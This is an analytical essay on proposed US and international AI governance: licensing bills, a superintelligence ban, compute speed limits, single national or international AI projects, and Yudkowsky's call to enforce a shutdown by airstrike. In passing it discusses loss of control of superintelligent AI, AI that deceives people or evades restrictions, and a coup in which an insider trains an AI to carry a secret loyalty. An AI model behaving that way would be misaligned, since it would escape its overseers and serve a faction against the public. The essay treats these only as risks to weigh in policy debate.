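The mildest proposal comes from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. His Secure AI Act (S.5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before they put it on the market. They would have to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it, and enter the model in a public register. The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. A new board would devise the tests for this.

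The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) calls this a "mandatory secure testing environment". The company would have to hand over its model but would not have to act on the results. The NSA could only offer guidance, and the company could release the model even if the agency had not finished testing it. King & Spalding therefore call it "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". In remarks that his office released, Warner argues for acting now, saying that the worst intelligence failures happened when officials recognised a threat and waited for the crisis. AIP's tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, lists no co-sponsors.

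The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493), by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Licensing would begin only after that. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

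The sponsors' early summary included systems that merely match people across many tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a higher bar in the finished bill, which covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The higher bar matters less because the bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get round restrictions and hack into computers, to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody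 could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, and using it only inside the company would count as deploying it.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead outlines a law based on five principles:

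- companies assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders test the models and audit the companies;
- independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI in turn;
- government and industry pace the frontier as a whole.

The November outline would let the government block a training run that it judged too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic's June framework would have let the government block or delay a model's deployment, so the November outline would allow it to intervene earlier. This fits the worry about self-improvement, since a model can speed up its maker's research without going on sale.

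In November Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Amodei, who heads a leading developer, now agree that automated AI research is the thing to regulate, though Amodei would slow it down rather than forbid it.

### One company under each proposal

Suppose an American start-up called Acme rents 30,000 H100s in Texas for six months and trains a model with about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Acme has spent $1.2 billion on research and has almost no revenue. The model is good at hacking and writes much of the code for its own successor, but Acme tells no one.

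Under Warner's bill, Acme would have done nothing wrong so far. It would have to give the NSA access only if it put the model on the market, and could apparently use it in-house indefinitely. If Acme sold the model without giving the NSA access, the Attorney General would send a notice, and Acme would have seven days to comply. After that, it could face a fine of at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. The minimum fine would total $36.5 million over a year, or about 3% of what Acme has spent on research. King & Spalding mention no prison term, injunction or seizure.

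A companion bill from Warner might reveal the building to officials, though not what it was computing. The bill would require data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use, and Acme's chips would draw nearly 40. An owner who knowingly failed to report could pay up to $100,000 a day. The minimum fine for keeping a frontier model from the NSA is the same, which suggests that Warner set it too low to deter anyone.

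The Sanders–Casar bill would apply to Acme much sooner, because training during the pause would itself be a violation. The finished model would also show at least two of the banned traits. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, although Cappelletti reports that this applies only "in some cases". Acme would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Its investors would also be at risk, because the bill forbids funding such a system. According to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so an executive who knew the model might have a banned trait and continued anyway could not use the lack of confirmation as a defence.

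Amodei's outline would let the government stop the run if officials knew about it. Evaluators working inside Acme would make that likely, but a company that hides a training run is unlikely to have let them in. If Acme defied an order to stop, the penalty would depend on the statute Congress wrote. Federal agencies normally ask a court for an injunction in such cases, and a judge can fine a company or jail its officers for contempt if they disobey it. If Congress also adopted the trigger from Anthropic's June framework, Acme's research budget would bring it under the law, but a start-up that had trained the same model for $900 million would not be covered.

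None of these proposals, as their sponsors and King & Spalding describe them, provides for the physical destruction of equipment. The closest provision, in the summary by Sanders and Casar, would have the new department "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". In context this means destroying the AI system, which a court could do by ordering the deletion of every copy of its weights. The Federal Trade Commission set a modest precedent in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. Deleting the weights would leave the chips intact, and their owner could rent them to someone else.

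### Who would write the rules

The usual political charge against these ideas is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors. Compulsory safety testing, for example, burdens a start-up more than a giant because a test costs both about the same. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

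People who want strict regulation have similar suspicions. The media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If all the leading companies slow down together, their current ranking may become fixed, which would benefit whoever is ahead.

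Amodei's proposals partly address this concern. The June framework exempts small firms, and a compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would constrain the leading companies most. A self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers would be more exposed to capture. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed such a body and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed it with them.

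The objection justifies barring companies from choosing their own examiners or setting the standard they must meet, but it is a weak reason to have no rules, because Congress can write rules that the industry did not ask for. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would hurt the leading companies most, so it cannot plausibly be said to favour them, even though some of their employees support it.

### A ban that reaches models already in use

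That bill's excessive breadth is a more serious problem. Reason notes that when Sanders and Casar announced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill bans both capabilities, so by its sponsors' own description it would outlaw the leading models now on the market and make possessing them illegal. The ban on deception may be broader still, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one.

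The bill's wording about research shows how hard such a line is to draw. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers any system that can "automate" research, by whatever amount. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. A phrase like "could lead to" superintelligence, backed by 20 years in prison, would invite a challenge on those grounds.

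Supporters may answer that the bill is deliberately broad. Sanders thinks it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their own leaders admit to losing control. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe. Anyone who agrees with him would accept losing some useful chatbots to prevent it. Casar, however, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The bill needs measurable thresholds to protect the AI he evidently wants to keep. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, praised them for taking it seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

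### Open-weight models and free speech

Open-weight developers would face burdens that other companies could avoid. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can do neither, so it has to get the decision right before release. Warner's bill covers models that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, and the sponsors' summary of the Ban Act has similar wording. An open-weight developer would therefore be responsible for how strangers might modify its model. The Ban Act's rule on possession would go further, because a university or hospital that downloaded a model with a banned trait could be committing a crime.

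These burdens, however, follow from a real difference in risk. If nobody can recall a model, a mistake in approving it is permanent, so it makes sense to test it more carefully. Congress could still protect the people who download such a model by placing the duty on the company that trained it and exempting users who do not retrain it for a dangerous purpose. Warner's bill comes closer to this, because its duties fall on providers.

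Publishing weights may also count as speech under the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption software. The court withdrew that ruling for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the case ended. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting DVD-copying code, reasoning that the order targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. Model weights look more like the DVD code, because people run them and hardly ever read them.

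Even so, a law that let officials refuse publication would face close scrutiny. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the government has had to decide such applications quickly and give applicants prompt access to a court. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until a department that has not been created had written its rules, so it would probably fail that test if judges treated weights as speech. Warner's bill is safer because the NSA could not refuse anything. A licence that covered only training would be easier to defend than either, since running chips for six months is conduct even if the resulting weights are speech.

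### Operators abroad and the three-month gap

A company might try to avoid a US licensing requirement by training its model in another country. Courts presume that US statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress states otherwise, so a licensing law that did not address training abroad would allow this. Congress could prevent much of it by applying the law to American companies and citizens wherever they work. The duties in Warner's bill apply when a model is sold, so the bill would also cover a model trained abroad and sold in the United States. US companies own most of the world's AI compute, so an operator that wanted to escape American law entirely would have to give up much of the available hardware.

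Foreign developers are harder to deal with because they never needed an American licence. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replies that no other industry may rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want no rules, but it does not address a Chinese laboratory that keeps training.

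Open-weight models from foreign companies would limit the effect of refusing a licence in the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. By this rough measure, if a US regulator had refused a licence to the leading American model, anyone with suitable hardware could have expected to download a comparable one about three months later from a company outside the regulator's reach.

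If the gap is *g* months and the followers continue at a fraction *f* of their present speed, a complete halt by the leaders buys

*g* ÷ *f* months

The followers need three months to catch up at full speed, or six if they slow to half speed, perhaps because they can no longer learn from new American models. The three-month gap also understates the American lead, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. But three months is half the time Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to take to catch up during a US pause, and they considered even the longer period far too short.

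Shorter delays would also reduce the lead. The 21 days in Warner's bill equal almost a quarter of it. A single wait of 60 to 90 days under Amodei's speed limit would use up between two-thirds and all of it if foreign developers did not wait too. Amodei's September plan therefore paired the slowdown with export controls and coordination with China.

Lawmaking takes far longer than three months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their present form before the current Congress ended. If they did pass, a new agency would still have to hire staff and write its tests.

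A short delay is still useful for some purposes. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. In that time, software companies could use a restricted American model to find and repair flaws before criminals had an open-weight equivalent. Such repairs are an example of resilience. Researchers who hope to solve alignment would need much longer, and an American licence could give them that time only if China also held its developers back.

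## Proposals for a single AI project

A licensing law leaves several companies building AI, each under pressure to keep up with the others, and has little effect on foreign developers. Some researchers and officials propose replacing these competitors with a single project, which alone would be allowed to train the most powerful models. Supporters of an international project want to end the race between countries. Many governments would own the project jointly and forbid everyone else, including their own companies, to compete with it. Supporters of a national project want one government, in practice that of the United States, to combine its companies' work and try to reach AGI or ASI before its rivals.

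### The Baruch Plan

The proposal for a single international AI project has a precedent in the Baruch Plan, which failed. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that the United States would give up its atomic bombs if the world placed atomic energy under an international authority. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security" and would license and inspect the rest, such as research reactors. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives.

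Baruch expected the monopoly to make inspection easier. If only the authority may run a dangerous plant, inspectors who find someone else running one don't have to work out what it is for. Proposals for an AI monopoly rely on the same reasoning.

Most of the plan came from a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants did not think inspection alone could control national programmes. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. Baruch kept that idea and added penalties, possibly including atomic attack, for offences such as running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto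 penalties. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for atomic violations because he feared that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for delay.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states destroying all atomic bombs within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it went no further.

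In public the Soviet Union objected mainly to losing the veto, but the veto was less important than either side claimed. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a veto could not stop them. The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle, because the United States wanted a survey of Soviet uranium first and would keep its own bombs until the controls worked. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

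Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin wanted a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had begun a crash programme in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Americans had also lost hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and were negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

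The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 after the more ambitious Baruch Plan had failed, inspects nuclear programmes but does not own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues from this history that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one failure is weak evidence for a general rule. But Baruch failed despite advantages that an AI negotiator would lack. Only one country had the weapon, governments ran all the important work, and people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

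### An international monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) apply the idea to AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of compute. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments that signed the treaty would require cloud companies to refuse larger runs and would check each other's enforcement. Runs between a lower threshold and this limit would be legal but subject to audits and reporting. AI for narrow purposes, such as reading medical scans, could continue as before.

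Limits of this kind become outdated quickly. GPT-6 Astra used more than 900 times as much computation as the suggested limit would allow. A thousand H100s, which draw little more than a megawatt, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and no satellite survey would find a cluster that small. Hausenloy and colleagues expected that MAGIC would have to lower the limit further as algorithms improved.

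To make the ban last, members would keep a directory of AI chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. MAGIC has no provision for military action, so a country that already owned enough chips, or could make them, could keep training models, though it might lose access to better chips.

Any country could join the project. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and China might champion it, perhaps after a few governments had imposed moratoriums at home. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries, but only vetted experts would have access to the research. These experts would work in separate teams, on machines cut off from the internet, possibly in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and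 try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

*Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute and promises "democratic oversight" of the project. Neither proposal settles who decides that a system is safe enough to make more capable, which is the hardest part of such oversight. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules and leave political feasibility aside. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol is encouraging for treaties in general but a weaker precedent for AI, because industry had substitutes for those chemicals and no government expected them to decide a war.

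People often call such proposals a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. CERN pools money for machines that no member could afford alone, but it does not forbid anyone else to build one. The comparison therefore leaves out the moratorium on other projects, without which a CERN for AI would be one more competitor.

The research organisation Forethought prefers a different model in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers it describes as work in progress. *An international project to develop AGI*, one of the papers, tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. In a podcast about the series, Forethought's Rose Hadshar discusses a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that eleven countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as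 commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

Intelsat's early voting rules show how a leading country can share control without giving it up. The American member held about 61% of the votes, and important decisions required the largest member's share plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could not be outvoted, but it could not pass an important decision alone. Washington would find this kind of arrangement much easier to accept than MAGIC. However, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second satellite network was harmless, but if China responded to a Western AGI coalition in the same way, the race would continue between two larger groups.

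### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast. He argues that officials will not leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understand that it would determine who wins wars, and he compares doing so to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government project to be running by 2027 or 2028.

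Aschenbrenner does not think the government would have to nationalise the leading companies. They might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for an enormous cluster. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join through a pact like the one under which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He says the United States would enforce this bargain if necessary, so under his plan it would police the rest of the world much as MAGIC would.

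In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, supported American leadership in AGI but thought the Apollo programme, which drew on the whole of society, was a better model than a secret weapons project.

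The US government has not followed the advice, and the leading American developers are still rivals. Axios (2025) reported a few months later that the Trump administration and Congress favoured light-touch regulation. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. In his order, he compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it builds AI tools for science at government laboratories and leaves the companies separate. The commission has also turned to other priorities. Its 2025 report led with a proposal for a new agency for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, and its members pressed for tighter chip controls in December 2026, according to appearances listed by the USCC.

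A president who came to favour a single project might not need a new law to create one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the available chips for its own project, it would in effect ban everyone else from frontier training. It is uncertain whether courts and Congress would tolerate this use of the Act.

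### What a single project might gain

Proponents of merging AI projects argue that competition pushes developers to cut corners. A company that stops to investigate a worrying result may fall behind a rival that does not, while a project without rivals could stop without that risk. They also argue that each additional developer increases the chance that somebody will build a misaligned system.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that these gains are smaller than they look. Regulation could also restrain a race between Western companies, and competition has some good effects, because rivals scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A single Western project would still be racing against China. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for a pause, but China might centralise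 in response, and might do so faster. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to stop when it was close to succeeding.

Security is the argument that Aschenbrenner considers sufficient by itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. Fewer projects also give thieves fewer targets. If *n* projects hold equally valuable models and each has an independent probability *p* of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is

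1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five projects each had an independent 10% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41%. A single project would therefore be safer even if its risk were three times that of any one company. But spies would try harder to steal from it because it would hold everything worth stealing, and a single theft would expose the whole programme. Forethought points out that governments could also protect several companies without merging them.

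The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the American public, but Soviet spies obtained key information about it. This makes the project an awkward precedent for Hausenloy and colleagues, who cite it as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. Concentrating AI development also means that an attack on one site, or one bad decision by its managers, could wreck the entire effort.

Supporters also argue that one project is easier to oversee than five. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralisation is wise, describes what good oversight would require. Staff would report on dangerous abilities when they appeared, at fixed intervals, and each time the project increased its computation by a set amount. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the project from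 training a new model.

Such a board would know more than any regulator does now, but outsiders would know less than they do now. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish their findings, whereas a classified project might never have disclosed it. Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

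### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the case for a national race to build ASI and argues that they make racing irrational. These assumptions are that ASI would give its first owner a military advantage decisive even against a nuclear-armed opponent, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The case for a race needs the first assumption because, if ASI improved a country's forces only gradually, others could catch up and coming second would not be a disaster.

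On these assumptions, a rival that sees the United States approaching ASI faces permanent subjection and has reason to attack before the project finishes. ("Sabotage as deterrence between the United States and China" covers proposals to rely on that threat.) Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what ASI means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might try to hide the project, but its data centres would be too large to conceal. Or the rival might expect to win, which implies a contest so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Good security does not solve the problem either, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing has more reason to use force.

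Even if the project escapes attack, the AI would have to improve extremely fast to overpower every other military before they could respond, leaving very little time to work out how to control it. If control failed, the system would by assumption be stronger than the armed forces of the country that built it. If control succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race to protect it.

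Governments might still race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%, or if it also counted the risks of war and a coup and put the total risk of building above 20%.

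Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their illustration, both countries score 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other gets nothing. For a country that believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is better when

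10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means *p* > 1/9, or about 11%. Verification could be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence.

This result depends heavily on the score of 2 for winning alone. Someone who thinks that the winner would probably control its ASI and keep its constitution might put that score at 9, and then each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would cooperate. At 10 or above, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. Aschenbrenner and his critics agree about the structure of the race but disagree about how good it would be to win alone.

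Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification is also open to question. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell the forbidden activity from civilian ones and check it without exposing other secrets, and that a giant ASI project would meet both conditions because nobody could hide its data centres. But the buildings are easier to recognise than what happens inside them, and Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. They also doubt that a treaty between rational states would need much enforcement. That may be true of the United States and China in their model, but it would not reassure either country about a government that denied the danger.

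Their argument is strongest against a national project that aims to develop advanced AI before other countries do. Including China in an international project would remove China's main reason to attack it, but would not remove the danger of losing control of the AI or settle who would be in charge.

### The danger of a coup

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. With several developers, each has to sell access to good models or lose customers to the others, so the rest of society has AI nearly as capable as the developers' own. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work more closely with the White House than any of five competing companies could, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

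A coup might then need very few people. Somebody inside the project could train the AI to have a secret loyalty to one person or faction. With no rival laboratories, fewer outside experts would have the skill and the motive to discover it. The government and the army would adopt the system because it was the best available, and would then be relying on an AI that served that person or faction.

Aschenbrenner thinks private control of superintelligence would be more dangerous than government control. He writes that private developers might be able to overthrow the government, and that some of them can't reliably control even their own employees. He argues that the US military could already seize power, but that centuries-old laws, courts and habits prevent it. He also points out that Americans don't give companies nuclear weapons as a check on the government's arsenal.

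He is right that a private monopoly would be worse than one under constitutional government. But he relies partly on generals' habit of refusing illegal orders, and that protection weakens when machines do the generals' work. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an ASI would have to follow constitutional principles even when its operators instruct it otherwise. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, and people working in secret and in a hurry are unlikely to learn how.

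How much weight the coup objection deserves depends partly on how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's researchers put the chance below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a single project that could stop development. MIRI prefers a halt with no project at all (see "A draft treaty that authorises force").

### Dividing the authority

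Defenders of a single project reply that a monopoly on building AI need not be a monopoly on using it. Forethought suggests that the project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Where several projects remain, it suggests making the leader sell the others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. It thinks such measures, if governments implemented them well, would leave very little risk of the leader gaining a decisive advantage. It has less faith in rules for restraining a monopoly because a monopoly, unlike competing companies, would not lose business by refusing to share its models, and it might ignore the rules once it was powerful enough.

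Giving other governments a veto makes such rules harder to ignore. Aschenbrenner hopes that allies would provide "helpful checks and balances". His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain agreed not to use the bomb against a third country without each other's consent. That agreement gives little reason for confidence, because Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 and Britain gave up its right of consent two years later.

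Baruch objected to a veto that protected violators from punishment. A veto on training a more powerful model would have a different effect, because a deadlock would keep the project from advancing. A well-designed charter could let a few members stop a training run, require a large majority to resume it, and give no member a veto over action against its own violations. However, a member with a secret programme at home could keep delaying the joint one while its own caught up.

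Voting rules also work only if the host country obeys them. Baruch planned to spread the dangerous nuclear plants around the world, and he estimated that a country that seized one would still need months to make a bomb. An AI project would probably have much of its computing capacity in one member country, because concentrating chips speeds up development, and a finished model can be used immediately. Members could encrypt the model's weights and divide the keys among several governments. But the chips have to decrypt a model to run it, so a host that took over a working data centre might still be able to use the model running there.

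## Yudkowsky's call to enforce a shutdown by airstrike

Eliezer Yudkowsky opposes even a single ASI project, because he thinks nobody knows how to build ASI safely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. His reply in TIME magazine proposed an indefinite shutdown, which governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary. A reporter soon raised the article at a White House briefing, and people still quote its sentence about airstrikes, often incorrectly.

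### What the TIME article asked for

Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everybody, could take at least half as long. He also expected developers to get only one attempt (see "The threat that proponents describe"). On those assumptions, a six-month pause would achieve very little.

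Yudkowsky therefore wanted governments to close every large cluster of GPUs, the graphics chips used to train AI, and to stop every large training run. A cap on compute, lowered over time, would limit whatever training remained. He considered an exception for AI that works only on biology and has never seen text from the internet, but he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad, and authorities would track every GPU sold.

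Governments and their armed forces would not be exempt from the shutdown. Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. If Washington kept a secret programme while threatening other countries' data centres, China would have good reason to treat the policy as a bid for supremacy.

Yudkowsky wanted other governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. Building the cluster would be enough to prompt an attack, so the strike could come before anyone had trained a dangerous model there.

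He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing an all-out nuclear war, and that the nuclear powers in the alliance would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

### Conventional weapons only

Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) wrote that TIME had given him one day to write the article, but that he thought he had worded the sentence carefully. He meant that states would use force to protect a ban that was already working. He was not encouraging anyone to attack one data centre in their own country while all the others kept running. He complains that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing" data centres, a word he did not use. The complaint is only half fair. The misquotation omits the important conditions he attached, but "bombing" accurately describes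 an airstrike.

Other opponents claim that he proposed using nuclear weapons on data centres. He replies that a conventional missile would do, and he calls the taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War. Before the TIME article, however, he had imagined aloud a future in which the United States and China had agreed by treaty to use nuclear weapons against violators. He has since said he was improvising, and has withdrawn the remark and apologised for it.

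On this reading, the nuclear risk in the article is that the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he says has around 50 bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell it sincerely that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for its rulers, but he would carry out the strike even if it might.

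His demands have also become slightly milder. In 2023 he wanted all large clusters closed. He now describes the aim of MIRI's draft treaty as gathering the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres, for use only under international supervision.

Yudkowsky defends his bluntness by arguing that wars often start because somebody fails to foresee a response. He cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's politely worded warnings himself and mistook them for softness. The example instead supports the lesson that a clear threat can fail because the other side does not believe it. Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence that March, and Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, assured him that the British were bluffing.

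### Weighing a strike against a war

Yudkowsky offers no calculation, but his position implies a comparison of two risks. An attack makes sense only if the extinction risk it removes, weighted by the harm of extinction, exceeds the war risk it adds, weighted by the harm of war:

(*a* − *b*) × *E* > *n* × *W*

Here *a* is the chance that the facility leads to human extinction if nobody attacks it, *b* is the chance that it still does so after an attack, and *n* is the chance that the attack sets off a nuclear war. *E* is the harm of extinction, and *W* is the harm of the nuclear war. The simpler inequality in "The threat that proponents describe" treated the two catastrophes as equally bad, but many people would survive most nuclear wars.

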